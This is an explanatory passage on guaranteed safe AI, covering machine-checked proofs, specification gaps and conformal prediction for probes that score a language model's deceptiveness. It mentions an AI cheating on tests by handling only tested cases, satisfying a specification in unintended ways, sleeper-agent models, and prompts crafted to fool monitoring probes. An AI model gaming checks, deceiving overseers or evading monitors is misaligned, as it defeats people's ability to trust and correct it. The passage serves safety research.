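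AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with proofs that a computer could check, and AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of much harder theorems. They can also write such proofs about software. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In early 2026 researchers used a general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

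People don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of code are enough for this checker. Dalrymple also points out that an AI can cheat on a test by handling only the cases in it, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

But the AI can satisfy the specification in a way its authors didn't want. The property proved for zlib is

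$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x.$$

A program that leaves every file unchanged has this property too, but it compresses nothing. The property also doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a damaged file that `compress` never produced. Someone has to think of these cases and add requirements for them, however skilled they are at proving.

Ammann makes the same point about the ARIA programme. As AI takes over the proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people should concentrate on checking those. AI can help by finding odd cases that a specification allows, such as the compressor that does nothing. Dickson doubted in 2024 that AI would help as much with models and specifications as with proofs. AI has improved enormously since, but his distinction is still useful, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct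 but only people can judge whether a specification describes what they want. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, nobody has checked that the guarantee covers what people want.

Large networks remain hard to verify even when proofs take less computation, because the work can still grow exponentially and it is often unclear which property to prove.

### Guarantees without reasons

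The last step of the founding argument combines guarantees with explanations that people can understand. A small ILP system provides both, because the rule that the verifier checks is also the reason for the decision. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 16 people in which reading a learned program helped participants apply a concept they couldn't work out themselves. The benefit shrank as the programs became more complicated.

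In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier can show that the tank won't overflow, but not why the AI chose that schedule over another. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require people to understand the proof, as long as they understand the program that checks it. This may be enough for a water company, but not for somebody who has lost a mortgage and wants the reason for the decision and a chance to dispute it.

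Because the approach makes the specification and the world model explicit, regulators and the public can read and challenge them before anyone uses the system. Residents might say, for example, that a minimum of 20 cubic metres is too low for fighting fires. This gives people a say in what "safe" means, which fits the centre's idea of well-placed confidence quite well. However, it shows them the system's rules, not why it made a particular decision.

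### Statistical guarantees

Where a proof is out of reach, a statistical guarantee can still quantify the uncertainty. The simplest kind comes from testing. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This conclusion is far from certain, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Testing for about three million miles would reduce that chance to 5%. Other drivers might also start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars, which would make the earlier test results a poor guide to future failures.

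Conformal prediction is a more flexible method. It turns a single prediction into a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose a program reads a language model's internal activity during a conversation and predicts how deceptive the model is being, from 0 to 100. To find out how far to trust it, researchers take $n$ conversations for which they already know the true score and record how far off each prediction was. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position

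$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of mistakes they will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 conversations and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$. If the 18th smallest error is 12 points, the program adds and subtracts 12 from every new prediction. A conversation with a predicted score of 30 gets the range 18 to 42.

If the new conversation is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions when all the errors are ranked by size. It exceeds 12 only if it is one of the two largest, so the chance that the range misses the true score is 2 in 20, or 10%. The method needs no assumptions about how the prediction program or the language model works, and either can be large. Greater certainty takes more data, though, and a 99% range needs at least 99 conversations.

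The range can change whether a company has a person review a conversation. If the company reviews conversations that score 40 or more, a prediction of 30 alone would not prompt a review, but a range that reaches 42 is a reason to do one.

However, the 90% is an average over all conversations. If the model is deceptive in 50 conversations out of 1,000, the ranges could miss the true score in all 50, and in 50 honest ones, and still be right 90% of the time. The guarantee fails if new conversations differ from the old ones, and an attacker would try to make them differ.

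Nicola Paoletti and Osvaldo Simeone at King's are working on the second problem. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy gave them £300,000 to develop "Verifiably Robust Conformal Probes". A probe, like the one in the example, is a simple program trained on a language model's internal activity. It can pick up signs of misbehaviour before they appear in the text. Ordinary probes work quite well, but they make mistakes, and people can write prompts that fool them. The new probes should give reliable ranges even when people try to fool them.

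Verification could help because a probe is so much smaller than the model it watches. Suppose a probe multiplies three internal values by 3, −2 and 1 and adds the results. If an attack can change each value by at most 0.5, it can move the score by at most

$$0.5 \times (3 + 2 + 1) = 3.$$

Widening the range by 3 points on each side, from 18–42 to 15–45, would then allow for any such attack that leaves the model's true deceptiveness unchanged. It is hard to know how far a cleverly worded prompt can change those internal values, since that depends on the whole language model.

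Paoletti and Simeone plan to test the probes on standard benchmarks for unethical intentions, deception, broken safeguards and "sleeper agents", which are models that behave normally until a trigger makes them act maliciously. The benchmarks have to supply the true scores, so people still have to decide what counts as deception. That can be hard, as with Ward's definition, which depends on what a model intends and believes.
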